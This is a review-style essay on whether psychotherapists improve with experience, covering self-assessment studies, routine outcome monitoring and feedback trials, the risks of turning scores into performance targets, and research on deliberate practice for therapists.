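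*Psychotherapy Expertise Should Mean Superior Outcomes and Demonstrable Improvement Over Time* (Goodyear, Wampold and colleagues, 2017) is a reply to Hill and colleagues by the same four researchers as the 2014 article. It describes an imaginary planet whose inhabitants play a game called Archarios alone, in 50-minute sets. Players keep score however they like and rarely see anyone else play. They talk about the game with growing sophistication, and the average player claims to be better than 80 percent of the others, but nobody improves. Goodyear and colleagues argue that many of these players would count as experts under Hill and colleagues' criteria. If experts are defined as the top 10 percent, there will always be some, even if nobody is any good.

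They are equally doubtful about ratings of performance, which depend on the rater's school of therapy and predict outcomes poorly. They compare such ratings to judging runners on style rather than speed. Emil Zátopek rolled and lurched as he ran, but he won three gold medals at the 1952 Olympics.

Goodyear and colleagues have the stronger case on whether practice makes therapists more helpful. Over 20 years, a therapist could gain experience, credentials, a reputation and a subtler understanding of clients without helping any more of them recover. Hill and colleagues' doubts about outcome scores are worth taking seriously, but they are reasons to measure outcomes more carefully and with more clients.

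### How many clients it takes to spot an improvement

Suppose a therapist with perfect records wants to know whether a new method works better than the old one, and it really is better, by a d of 0.1. That is about 2 points on the OQ-45, using the spread of clients' changes at the university center. Gains this small matter because five of them would come to 10 points if they added up, which would be a big improvement for a whole caseload.

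The number of clients needed for each method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 means that if the methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference large enough to count as evidence only 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 means that the therapist has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The factor of 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. With a d of 0.1, the therapist needs about 1,570 clients per method, or 3,140 in all. Half the therapists at the university center had 19 or fewer clients.

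With 19 clients split between the two methods, the true difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, or 26 points on the OQ-45, for the therapist to have the same chance of detecting it. The average client improves by less than that over the whole treatment.

Therapists would struggle to identify the better method even if they didn't require the standard of proof that a journal would demand. If a therapist with 19 clients simply adopted whichever method had done better so far, they would pick the better one only about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. To pick the better one four times in five, they would need about 142 clients per method.

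Adjusting for clients' initial scores and circumstances would help a little. If these explained a quarter of the variation in improvement, the therapist would need about 1,180 clients per method instead of 1,570. Bigger differences take far fewer clients to find, only 63 per method for a d of 0.5. So a therapist might learn from experience to drop a really bad technique, but not to choose between two decent ones. All these figures apply only if the therapist assigns the methods at random, which hardly anyone does in ordinary practice.

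Therapists see few outcomes, but they could learn instead from clients' reactions, since they see dozens in a single session. This works only to the extent that reactions predict recovery, and even the working alliance predicts it only weakly. A therapist who learns from reactions will get better at producing good reactions, but clients' recovery may improve much less.

### How therapists rate their own results

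Therapists tend to rate themselves highly, even though they have little evidence of how good they are. In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) mailed a survey to 500 professionals in private practice, including psychologists, psychiatrists, counselors and social workers, and 129 replied. Respondents rated their overall skills and performance as a percentile among colleagues with similar credentials. The average rating was about the 80th percentile. A quarter put themselves at the 90th or higher, and nobody rated themselves below the 50th.

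The respondents also thought that 77 percent of their clients improved and that fewer than 4 percent got worse. Almost half said none of their clients got worse. Walfish and colleagues compare these guesses with a study of about 6,000 patients in routine care, in which roughly a third improved and 8 percent got worse.

Only 26 percent of the therapists surveyed replied, so they could all have been above average, but only if nobody in the weaker half replied. The wording probably affected the numbers more. The question explained the scale by giving 25 percent as below average, 50 as average and 75 as above average, and the most common answer was 75. Anyone who felt somewhat above average would naturally have written that, so the exact percentiles don't mean much. The estimates of client improvement are also hard to check, because nobody measured how the clients did, and respondents could have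 counted changes too small to meet a questionnaire's cut-off as "significant symptom reduction".

Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) compared therapists' predictions with their clients' outcomes in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure*. Walfish and colleagues give the main figures. The therapists expected 91 percent of clients to do well, but only 40 percent did. Forty clients left treatment worse off, and the therapists had predicted this for one of them. With so few cases, the therapists' true detection rate could be as high as 13 percent, which would still be very low. A statistical method that used clients' questionnaire scores had flagged 85 percent of the deteriorating clients by their third session.

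Therapists rarely face consequences for this kind of optimism. If 8 percent of clients deteriorate, a therapist who expects no one to deteriorate will be right 92 percent of the time, but wrong about the clients whose treatment most needs to change. Therapists may also not notice deterioration while it is happening. Goodyear and colleagues cite a study that searched the case notes of patients who had gotten worse and found that therapists often failed to record the decline at the session when it occurred.

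### Whether modest therapists do better

Constantino, Boswell and colleagues (2023), in *Therapist Perceptions of Their Own Measurement-Based, Problem-Specific Effectiveness*, compared therapists' ratings of themselves with their clients' outcomes. The 50 therapists worked in a community mental health system in the American Midwest and had practiced for an average of 17 years since getting their licenses. A total of 1,363 past patients had filled out a questionnaire on 12 areas, including depression, anxiety, sleep and work, before and after treatment.

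For each area, the researchers used data from about 28,000 other patients to predict how much each patient should have improved, given their initial severity and circumstances. They classed a therapist as effective in that area if the therapist's average patient reliably improved more than predicted, ineffective if the average patient improved less, and neutral otherwise. The therapists rated their own effectiveness in each area without seeing these results.

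In seven of the 12 areas, at least half the therapists placed themselves in a higher category than their results supported, including 82 percent for anxiety and 76 percent for depression. There was no area in which most therapists underrated themselves. In 11 areas, their ratings predicted their actual category no better than chance. The exception, psychosis, may have been luck, since 12 independent tests have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one such result by accident. None of the six therapists who were effective with psychosis rated themselves as effective.

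The wording of the rating scale probably exaggerates how much the therapists overrated themselves. The scale asked how often they were effective, and answering "usually effective" or "always effective" counted as claiming to be effective. But the researchers categorized therapists by comparing their patients with similar patients elsewhere. A therapist whose depressed patients usually improve, as similar patients do with other therapists, could truthfully answer "usually effective" and still count as overconfident. This could have happened often, because the average therapist was neutral in about ten of the 12 areas. The wording matters less for the finding that ratings didn't track results, although a study of 50 therapists could have missed a modest ability to judge oneself.

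Therapists who overestimated themselves in more areas had patients with worse overall outcomes, and therapists who underestimated themselves had patients with better ones. Measured in standard deviations of the general population, patients' final distress was 0.03 higher for each area their therapist overestimated and 0.06 lower for each area their therapist underestimated. Both associations were stronger among patients who started out in worse shape.

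But a therapist with excellent results has more room to underestimate them and less room to overestimate them. When Constantino and colleagues adjusted for the number of areas in which each therapist was effective, overestimation was no longer associated with worse outcomes overall, though it still was for patients with more severe problems. Underestimation was still associated with better outcomes in a separate analysis that adjusted for the number of areas in which the therapist was ineffective.

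That check does not address the more important problem, which is that underestimation may partly be a sign of good results. A therapist who is effective in an area can underestimate their effectiveness by answering "sometimes effective," but one with average results would have to answer "usually ineffective," which no therapist did for quality of life. The researchers also used the same patients to classify the therapists and to measure the outcomes.

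Other studies give some support to the idea that doubt helps. Constantino and colleagues cite studies by Nissen-Lie and colleagues in which therapists who reported more doubt about their own clinical skills got better results, though only on measures of how clients got on with other people. Doubt may help therapists notice sooner that treatment is going badly, or skilled therapists may doubt themselves more because they see more of their own mistakes. Constantino and colleagues suggest cultivating humility in training if further studies confirm their findings, but that would help clients only if doubt itself improves therapy.

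### Whether confidence grows with experience

The respondents in Walfish and colleagues' survey were 53 years old on average, and most of Constantino and colleagues' therapists were well past training. These studies show that established therapists think well of themselves. Neither study followed therapists from the start of their careers, so the therapists may have been just as confident in graduate school. People in other professions overrate themselves too. Walfish and colleagues describe a study of 92 engineers at General Electric who put themselves at the 78th percentile on average, with only two placing themselves in the bottom half.

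Therapists may well become more confident with practice. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, not on how good it is, so weak but consistent evidence can make them overconfident. Therapists get this kind of evidence from years of watching clients improve, many of whom would have improved anyway. Goodyear and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of diagnosis in which clinicians agreed with one another more as they gained experience but didn't become more accurate. Clinicians could easily mistake this agreement for a sign that their skills had improved.

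This evidence is indirect, since therapists can agree about a diagnosis without being confident in their results. In a better test, therapists would start predicting each client's outcome in their first year of training, and researchers would check whether the gap between prediction and result widens as they gain experience.

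## Measuring clients' progress and alerting the therapist

Therapists often don't notice when a client is getting worse. They could catch more of these cases by comparing each client's scores with those of similar past clients, which is the idea behind routine outcome monitoring (ROM). Clients fill in a standard questionnaire throughout treatment, and software shows the results to the therapist and often to the client. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, De Jong and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into collecting the data, feeding them back and adapting the treatment.

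Lambert's group published the first trial in 2001, and several countries, including England, Norway and Australia, now require services to measure outcomes. Most therapists still don't measure them regularly. *The impact of measurement based care at scale* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that fewer than one in five mental health providers have adopted ROM and only about one in 20 follow an evidence-based schedule.

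### Following one client through the Trier system

Barkham and colleagues give the example of a client at the University of Trier in Germany. The university's clinic uses software called the Trier Treatment Navigator, which Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Working Towards the Development and Implementation of Precision Mental Healthcare*.

Before treatment begins, the software uses the records of 1,234 former clients to estimate the new client's risk of dropping out. It also finds up to 30 former clients who most resemble the new one and compares how they did with three ways of beginning treatment: solving problems, building motivation or mixing the two. It recommends one only if the similar clients who began that way had improved by at least 0.1 standard deviations more by session 10 than those who began in either other way.

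At the start of every session, the client fills in an 11-item symptom checklist. The software plots the score on a graph next to an expected recovery curve, which it calculates from the scores of similar former clients. The graph also shows a failure boundary above the curve. A client whose score goes over this boundary is "not on track", meaning their progress is worse than expected from similar past clients. The software calculates a separate boundary for each client and updates it for each new session using the scores so far.

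At session 9, this client's score crosses the boundary and a warning appears on the therapist's screen.

Setting the boundary takes judgment, because one close to the expected curve will catch more failing treatments but also flag many clients who would have been fine. Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010), in *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, pooled six trials of a similar system that uses the OQ-45. Of the 6,151 clients, 1,382 (22 percent) went off track. Usually only 5 to 10 percent of adults end treatment worse off than they began, so most of these warnings probably concerned clients who would not have deteriorated, though some might not have improved either. A false alarm need not do much harm if it only leads to a few extra questions.

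The warning doesn't show what has gone wrong, so the Trier system also has clinical support tools, which are questionnaires and suggestions that help a therapist find the obstacle and decide what to change. Every fifth session, the client answers extra questions covering five areas: suicide risk, motivation and goals, the working alliance, social support and life events, and control of emotions. In this case the software puts an exclamation mark next to motivation and goals and another next to the working alliance. The therapist can click on either one to see the client's most worrying answers, questions to think about, and suggested techniques with videos, exercises and worksheets. The clinic also invites therapists with off-track clients to a meeting to discuss their cases.

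The therapist then refocuses the treatment on those two areas. If the client and therapist have been working toward different things, for example, the therapist might spend session 10 finding out what the client wants from therapy. The client keeps filling in the checklist, so the therapist can see within a few weeks whether the change is helping.

In other cases the obstacle lies outside therapy. Barkham and colleagues cite studies that linked deterioration more closely to suicidality, low motivation, life events and a lack of social support than to the alliance. A therapist who judges progress by how well the sessions go could easily overlook a client's divorce or isolation.

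Warnings may also help by making therapists less optimistic. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas, Wolpert and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which therapists estimated each client's chances of improving at sessions 1, 5 and 10. Therapists who got no feedback overestimated the chances every time. Those who saw scores without warnings were just as optimistic, but they overestimated by less because their clients did better. Therapists who received warnings and support tools had lowered their expectations by session 10.

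### How much clients gain

The largest analysis of these systems, published by de Jong and colleagues in 2021, covered 58 studies and 21,699 clients. It compared clients whose therapists received feedback with clients who had the usual treatment without it. Feedback improved symptoms by an average d of 0.15, a little under 3 points on the OQ-45, and by 0.17 among clients who were not on track.

With feedback, 20.9 percent of clients dropped out, compared with 24.5 percent without it. Some studies counted people who quit the research together with people who quit treatment, so the effect on staying in therapy may be smaller. The share of clients who deteriorated was 4.6 percent with feedback and 5.4 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback made no clear difference to the number of sessions. Only four studies followed up with clients a month or more after therapy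 ended, too few to tell whether the benefit lasts.

Barkham and colleagues convert the d of 0.15 into a "success rate difference" of about 8 percentage points. Their figures match this formula:

success rate difference = 2Φ(d / √2) − 1

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With a d of 0.15, the answer is 0.085. If you pick one client at random from the feedback group and one from the comparison group, the client with feedback will have improved more about 54 percent of the time and less about 46 percent of the time. The difference between those percentages is the 8 points.

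The number of extra recoveries depends on how many clients would have recovered anyway, so this result does not mean eight more recoveries per 100 clients. At the American university center that Goldberg and colleagues studied, 42 percent of clients finished outside the clinical range. If every client there had done better by 0.15 standard deviations, about 48 percent would have finished outside it, or six more in every 100. That would still be a worthwhile gain from a questionnaire that takes a few minutes and works with any kind of therapy.

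The average covers very different kinds of feedback. Some systems give therapists only the raw scores, others add the expected course, and the most elaborate include clinical support tools as well. De Jong and colleagues' 2021 analysis compared these for clients who were not on track:

| What the therapist received | Studies | Effect (d) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
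| Scores and expected course | 16 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Scores, expected course and support tools | 6 | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.50 |

This is the order you would expect if therapists need a standard to compare a score with, and then some idea of what to do about it. But the rows come from different studies, which also differed in their clients, countries and questionnaires. De Jong and colleagues point out that the support tools came with one system, the OQ System developed by Lambert's group, so something else about that system could explain part of the advantage.

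A trial by Harmon and colleagues, one of the six that Shimokawa and colleagues pooled, gives firmer evidence. It randomly assigned which off-track clients' therapists would get the support tools, and those clients did better. In the pooled data, the tools combined with feedback had an effect of 0.44 compared with no feedback. Shimokawa and colleagues also calculated an effect of 0.53, but this left out clients who didn't complete the procedure. Only 217 of the 415 clients assigned to the tools remained, and they may have been the more committed ones.

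It is less clear whether warnings help on their own. The 2025 review describes a trial in which the only difference in technology was that one group of therapists got warnings. Their off-track clients did better, but those therapists had also learned how to work through obstacles with a supervisor. Other studies found no benefit from warnings alone.

### Why some reviewers are unconvinced

In 2016, Kendrick and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of feedback for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.16. The reviewers found too little evidence to support the practice, as McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024) note in *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*. For clients who were not on track, the reviewers estimated an effect of 0.22, which was clearly above zero.

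The Cochrane review does not rule out the 2021 analysis's effect of 0.15, which is within the Cochrane interval, and it had data on only 3,696 clients. In 2023, Rognstad and colleagues analyzed 13,807 clients and found an effect of 0.14 overall and 0.29 for those not on track. With this much data, it is hard to argue that feedback has no average effect on the scores. It is less certain that the scores accurately measure how much better clients feel.

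In most of the studies, researchers measured outcomes with the same questionnaire that supplied the feedback. De Jong and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 in those studies and 0.08 in studies with a separate measure. Clients who have discussed a questionnaire with their therapist every week may start to answer it differently. McAleavey and colleagues describe interviews in which clients said they adjusted their answers to steer the treatment or to manage the impression they made.

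The second widely used system, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, may be especially open to this, because clients often fill in its rating scale in front of the therapist. In studies of that system, the effect was 0.35 on its own scale and 0.15 on other questionnaires. The scale may pick up real changes that the other questionnaires miss, but clients may also give better ratings out of politeness. If 0.08 is the true effect, feedback would produce about three extra recoveries per 100 clients at the university center instead of six.

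Another reason for caution is that some of the studies were co-written by developers of the systems they tested. The 2010 paper discloses that Lambert is a part owner of OQ Measures, the company that holds the copyright to the OQ-45. Across all clients, the effect was 0.21 in studies with a developer among the authors and 0.12 in other studies. That difference could be due to chance, but de Jong and colleagues also found that developers' studies reported larger effects for off-track clients, the group for which support tools look most impressive.

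De Jong and colleagues also rated 31 percent of the randomized trials, and all of the non-randomized studies, as having a high risk of bias. But poor design alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since the studies with a low risk of bias found a slightly larger effect, 0.20.

Effects have also been shrinking, by about 0.02 for each year since 2001. At that rate, studies published ten years apart would differ by 0.2, more than the average effect. Some of the decline may come from comparison groups. As monitoring has spread, more of the clients who are meant to go without it get a light version.

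A newer form of ROM collects symptom data between appointments, usually by phone. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (Machleid, Michnevich et al., 2026) pooled nine randomized trials, which included people with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. It found mostly small benefits and concluded that the evidence was still limited. Participants generally knew they were receiving the intervention, which can affect how people rate their symptoms.

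### Clients whom feedback may discourage

Some trials found no benefit. In one that Barkham and colleagues cite, therapists received feedback only every three months, which is not often enough to correct a failing treatment. Others involved very unwell clients, including those at a Dutch psychiatric emergency service.

Feedback may have made things worse in some of these trials. Barkham and colleagues report that clients with severe problems reacted badly to negative feedback when their therapists had no support tools. Another study followed Dutch patients in residential or day treatment for personality disorders. Over the first six months of feedback, patients with "cluster B" disorders, which include borderline personality disorder, were more distressed than those with "cluster C" disorders, which involve more anxiety. The difference had disappeared by nine months.

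These results come from a few trials and from subgroups within them, so they may not hold up. But they are plausible, because a graph showing that you are doing worse than people like you can be discouraging, particularly if nobody suggests what to do next.

### Whether therapists use the scores

Feedback can't change a treatment if the therapist doesn't look at it. In a 2012 Dutch trial that de Jong and colleagues cite, only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only their clients benefited. In another trial, a third of the therapists never opened a report. A study of therapists' notes found that they used the data in about one session in five.

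Average effects could therefore hide a larger benefit. If half the therapists in a trial ignored the reports, an average effect of 0.15 could reflect a gain of 0.3 for clients whose therapists read them and no gain for the others. The real figure is probably lower, because therapists who choose to read the reports may also be more conscientious in other ways. McAleavey and colleagues report that in a randomized trial of the Trier system with 538 clients, clients did better by about 0.3 if their therapist followed the software's recommended strategy for the first ten sessions. The same doubt applies to this result, because the therapists chose whether to follow the recommendation.

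Forand and colleagues, some of whom work at the American therapy company Two Chairs, report that the company introduced ROM in 2021. Clients completed more than 90 percent of the surveys, but their results hardly changed, and therapists reportedly saw little point in it. In 2023 the company tried again with proper training. Therapists took four 45-minute online courses, joined practice groups, and submitted recordings in which they introduced the questionnaires to a client and responded to a change in symptoms. Those who didn't pass got coaching and submitted new recordings.

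The study compared 18,721 clients who were in treatment before, during or after the training. Average improvement in depression and anxiety rose from roughly 21 to 26 percent. This is encouraging because clients had been filling in the surveys all along, and the main change was in how therapists used them. But the study had no comparison group, and the company also improved its software and began hiring therapists who were open to using measures. The analysis also left out clients who quit before their fourth session.

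Keeping therapists interested is also hard. Williams, Aarons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care*, randomly assigned 21 American youth clinics to standard training in the OQ System or the same training plus a year of coaching for the clinics' leaders. These clinics saw several hundred young people a year. At the end of the coaching year, therapists in the coached clinics were looking at feedback for about eight more young people per clinic each month. Almost two years later, the advantage had shrunk to between one and two.

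The obstacles are partly practical, such as clumsy software and a lack of time, and partly personal. *Barriers and facilitators in the implementation of routine outcome monitoring* (2026) pooled 58 qualitative studies of therapists' experiences. Therapists' use of ROM depended on their workplace, their clients and the system they had, and on whether they found the scores useful and were open to feedback on their work. This is a problem because the therapists most sure of their own judgment may benefit most from having it checked.

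### Whether feedback makes therapists more alike

If alerts catch problems that weaker therapists would have missed, they should help those therapists' clients the most. Delgadillo, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, using data on 4,549 clients and 131 therapists from six trials. Differences between therapists accounted for 1.1 percent of the variation in clients' final OQ-45 scores overall. Feedback was associated with a reduction to 0.9 percent, a statistically significant relative reduction of 18 percent.

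In practice the change is tiny. The gap between a therapist one standard deviation above average and one who is one standard deviation below shrinks from a d of about 0.21 to 0.19, a reduction of less than half a point on the OQ-45.

The Two Chairs study found the opposite pattern. Nearly all the therapists with enough data improved after the training, but those who already had the best results improved more. This is unlikely to be a statistical accident, because therapists with unusually good results in one period tend to slip back toward the average in the next. Both findings could be right. An alert gives every therapist the same information, and weaker therapists are more likely to need it. Bringing up a bad score with a client and changing course takes skill, so good therapists may benefit more from training in how to do it.

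### Whether therapists improve or only their treatments

The trials show that feedback can lead to successful case adjustment, but they tell us much less about skill growth.

In all six trials that Shimokawa and colleagues pooled, the same therapists treated some clients with feedback and others without it. This helps isolate the effect of feedback by controlling for the therapists' general ability, but it also means that the trials could not have detected growth in the therapists' skill. Suppose a therapist gets several alerts about lonely clients and learns to ask everyone about their friends and family in the first session. The clients without feedback would benefit too, so the difference between the two groups would shrink and the trials would underestimate how much feedback helped.

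To test whether feedback makes therapists more skilled, researchers could give it to one group for two years and not to another, then stop the feedback and compare how much each group's new clients improve. If the first group's clients improved more, its therapists would have learned something that didn't depend on the software.

The indirect evidence isn't very encouraging. The therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' study could look up their clients' OQ-45 scores for years, but their results didn't improve. A Norwegian trial that Barkham and colleagues cite is more hopeful, because feedback helped clients who joined later more than those who joined at the start. The therapists may have been learning, or the clinic may have become better at running the system. But if the therapists were learning how to use feedback, their later clients would benefit only while the feedback continued. The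 therapists at Two Chairs also still had the scores when their results improved, so their improvement may depend on continued feedback too.

Alerts alone probably won't improve therapists' skills much. An alert shows that a client is doing badly, and the tools may show that the client has lost faith in the goals of treatment. The therapist can fix that without learning what they did in an earlier session to cause it, or practicing a better approach. A later client may then have the same problem and set off the same alert.

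### Turning scores into performance targets

Most therapists see too few clients for a clinic to rank them reliably, even if it has outcome scores for every client. If managers used the scores to set pay, many of the bonuses would go to therapists whose scores were high by chance.

A target also gives therapists reasons to improve the scores without improving the treatment. A therapist could avoid clients with long-standing problems, not hand out the form when a client has had a bad week, or tell clients they would appreciate a good score. Clients may go along with this if they like the therapist. The scores would then become less accurate, and therapists would be most likely to overlook the clients who were getting worse.

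Alliance ratings are even easier to inflate. A therapist can often get a better rating by agreeing with the client and avoiding painful subjects, even if the client needs to face them. Two Chairs used therapists' average alliance scores as a performance measure but dropped the practice during the 2023 retraining, after its quality improvement team judged it inappropriate. This was a management decision, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much therapists had changed their behavior to raise their scores.

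The prospect of being ranked can do harm even if no manager ever ranks therapists. De Jong and colleagues' 2025 review lists fear of being evaluated among the reasons therapists resist ROM, and warns clinics against misusing the data to evaluate them. A therapist who thinks a bad score will count against them has a reason not to collect scores, and a client who suspects the same may give more favorable answers to protect the therapist.

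Clinics can make better use of bad scores by treating them as a reason to offer the therapist help. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, a research review, lists the chance to discuss scores with a knowledgeable supervisor among the conditions for feedback to work. Therapists then have to be willing to discuss the clients who are doing worst.

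## Rehearsing specific skills with correction

Alerts can improve one client's treatment without making the therapist more skilled. Between performances, musicians and athletes pick out something they do badly and repeat it, with a coach correcting them, until they do it well. Some psychologists think therapists should train the same way.

K. Anders Ericsson, who studied how people become experts, called this deliberate practice. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Development of Highly Effective Psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) quotes Ericsson and Lehmann's 1996 definition of it as "individualized training activities" that improve specific aspects of performance "through repetition and successive refinement." The task has to be just beyond what the person can already do, and the person has to keep checking the results. Ordinary work doesn't count, because it mostly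 repeats skills the person already has. Experts need deliberate practice too. The paper cites a study in which older expert pianists had to continue it to maintain their level.

### Choosing a skill and practicing it

Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018), in *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy*, adapted the idea for therapists. Their version combines clear learning objectives pursued over a long period, a coach, immediate and continuing feedback, and repeated refinement. The objectives should come from the therapist's own results, which routine outcome monitoring can supply. For example, if the scores show that a therapist's clients rarely recover when they complain about the therapy early on, the therapist could work on responding to complaints.

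*Integrating Deliberate Practice Into Group Supervision* (Rosén, 2025) describes a routine for this that a group of Swedish psychiatrists used while learning psychotherapy. The trainee brings a clip of one to three minutes from a recorded session that went badly. The trainee and supervisor work out what the patient was doing and what the trainee tried that failed. They then agree on a small goal, with criteria specific enough for other people to check, such as using the patient's own words and speaking tentatively.

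Someone plays the patient and repeats the difficult statement, and the trainee answers. Each of the other trainees gives feedback on one criterion. The trainee then rates the difficulty from 0 to 10. A rating between 3 and 7 is about right. Outside that range, the supervisor adjusts the task, for example by having the "patient" sound more or less upset. The supervisor also watches how the trainee reacts. Sighing or squirming suggests the difficulty is about right, but a trainee who looks relaxed needs something harder, and one who goes blank needs something easier. After several rounds, the trainee gets homework.

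The last step is to check whether later clients do better. This is the hardest part because detecting even a large improvement takes so many clients. In the meantime, the therapist has to rely on the coach's opinion of what a good answer sounds like.

### Answering an angry client

In *Supplementary Materials to Improving Responses to Challenging Scenarios in Therapy*, Chow and colleagues describe trying one such exercise with ten psychologists in Singapore. Each psychologist watched a video of an actor playing an angry client and answered as if the client were sitting opposite. Two raters scored each recorded answer for emotional expression, warmth, empathy and ability to build an alliance. They used a scale from the interpersonal skills test that had helped predict therapists' results in Anderson and colleagues' 2009 study.

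Each psychologist did this five times. They got no feedback after the first attempt, but after each of the next three they received advice based on their scores. The fifth video showed a different angry client, to test whether the psychologists had learned something general.

Suppose the client complains that the therapist just sits there nodding. The therapist might first answer, "It sounds like you're upset. Can you tell me more?" The advice for this scene has three tiers. In the first, the therapist names the anger, acknowledges who it is aimed at, and then names the hurt underneath. The guide also discourages "therapist-speak" such as "it sounds like." In the second, the therapist agrees with whatever is true in the complaint, takes responsibility and suggests a way forward. A revised answer might be, "You're angry with me, and you're right. I sat here nodding while you felt alone with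 this. Could we work out what would be more useful?" In the third, the therapist expresses respect for the client or points out a pattern that also appears in the client's other relationships.

The psychologists' scores rose modestly when they tried again without feedback, and rose more after they received advice. The improvement carried over to the new client. Miller and colleagues had reported in 2018 that reflection alone brought no improvement. This study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same video four times. The scene was realistic enough that one psychologist felt overwhelmed and had to leave the room for a while.

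A reply that impresses the raters may not help a real client. Therapists following the guide should look for something they genuinely agree with, rather than agree just to pacify the client. But raters who see only one reply can't tell whether agreeing will lead to useful work in later sessions or just end an uncomfortable moment.

### Whether therapists get better at the exercises

The evidence is strongest for improvement on the exercises themselves. Chow, Lu and colleagues followed the pilot with a randomized trial, published in 2025 and summarized in Simply Psychology's *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy*. Seventy-two therapists watched eight videos of difficult clients, including some who were hopeless or reluctant, and wrote replies. One group received feedback on its scores, and the other was told only to reflect on how to improve.

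According to the supplementary materials, the feedback group's average score rose from 16.6 on the first video to 21.4 on the last, while the comparison group's fell from 18.3 to 16.0. The final difference between the groups is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for research on therapists. But almost half the feedback group and a third of the comparison group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most motivated. The feedback also followed the headings of the scoring scale, so participants were learning what the raters wanted.

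The comparison group rated its own replies more favorably than the feedback group rated theirs, even though the comparison group's scores weren't improving. Across all participants, self-ratings did not correlate significantly with scores. Therapists who practice without correction could therefore easily believe they are getting better.

Westra and colleagues' trial, *Testing a Deliberate Practice Workshop for Developing Appropriate Responsivity to Resistance Markers*, randomly assigned 88 community therapists to one of two workshops on clients who resist or feel torn about change. The same presenter taught a traditional workshop and a practice workshop, in which therapists responded repeatedly to re-created moments of resistance and got feedback as a group. Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, report that therapists in the practice workshop responded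 better to simulated clients right after the workshop and three months later. The lasting effect is encouraging because gains from the usual training in this kind of work tend to be modest and fade quickly without further support (Norouzian, 2023).

Other trials also suggest that deliberate practice improves skills. *The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice* (2024), a systematic review, found seven separate randomized trials, and Rosén cites two reviews that found consistent evidence of improvement. However, these skills were measured in exercises. Anderson and colleagues' test helped predict client outcomes, but among therapists who had not been coached for it. If coaching teaches therapists to produce high-scoring replies, their scores could rise without their clients doing any better.

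### Whether clients rate the alliance higher

Lagerberg and colleagues describe a study of seven doctoral students who took an eight-hour workshop and four individual training sessions. Afterwards the students rated their own skills and their alliances with clients higher, but the clients' ratings of the alliance did not change significantly.

Lagerberg and colleagues then ran their own pilot trial with 37 Swedish therapists who practiced CBT. Eighteen took an online course and 19 went on a waiting list. The course had eight weekly 75-minute sessions, each with 55 minutes of role-play in groups of two or three. One therapist played a client, another answered, and they repeated the scene after feedback. Patients rated the alliance anonymously before and after the course.

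The course had no clear effect. Patients' ratings of the alliance fell by 0.40 standard deviations among the trained therapists and rose by 0.49 among those waiting to take it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. These results don't show that the training did harm, because the researchers collected only 64 ratings after the course, fewer than two per therapist. The ratings were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the same patients had answered both times. The study didn't measure symptoms, and alliance is only a rough guide to outcome.

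The course was also a weak version of deliberate practice. A master's student led the sessions, and other trainees gave most of the feedback, although the manual calls for a trained supervisor. Everyone practiced the same seven skills, regardless of their weaknesses. In *Can "Deliberate Practice" Make Things Worse?*, Chow responds to the trial by arguing that therapists need to work just outside their comfort zones. A fixed list of skills makes this hard, although participants could adjust the difficulty of each scene.

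### Whether clients recover

Chow and colleagues' 2015 study measured client outcomes in a British network of therapists whose clients regularly completed a ten-item questionnaire on distress. Seventeen therapists, who had treated 1,632 clients, estimated how many hours a week they spent alone trying to improve their skills. Clients of therapists who reported more hours finished with slightly less distress, after adjusting for their initial distress. Therapists in the top quarter for outcomes reported about 2.8 times as many hours as the others.

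That ratio compares just seven therapists with eight others, because two didn't answer the question. Hours of practice explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in client outcomes. But in the larger sample of 69, differences between therapists accounted for only 5.1 percent of the variation, so practice would explain about 6 percent of those differences.

Even that estimate is doubtful. The therapists reported their hours from memory, and those with the worst results were less likely to take part. The researchers tested four measures of how therapists spent their time and found a link for only this one. Its p-value was 0.037, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in 27. That is not statistically significant after the usual correction for running four tests. Therapists who practice a lot may also be more conscientious in other ways. Lagerberg and colleagues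 cite a later study that failed to replicate the result.

A 2016 study by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues is more promising. It followed 153 therapists and 5,128 clients at a Canadian agency for seven years. According to Addiction Counselor CE's *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, the agency collected outcome data and used them in agency-wide training sessions, where therapists discussed specific cases, especially those that weren't progressing. Therapists rehearsed plans for improvement and practiced skills, and an outside consultant met with them for two hours a month.

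Average outcomes improved by a d of 0.035 a year. The university center that Goldberg and colleagues studied shows the more usual course:

| | Canadian agency | American university center |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 153 | 170 |
| Clients | 5,128 | 6,591 |
| Use of outcome scores | Case reviews, consultation and practice | Left to each therapist |
| Average change per year (d) | +0.035 | −0.012 |
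| Change over seven years at that rate (d) | +0.25 | −0.08 |

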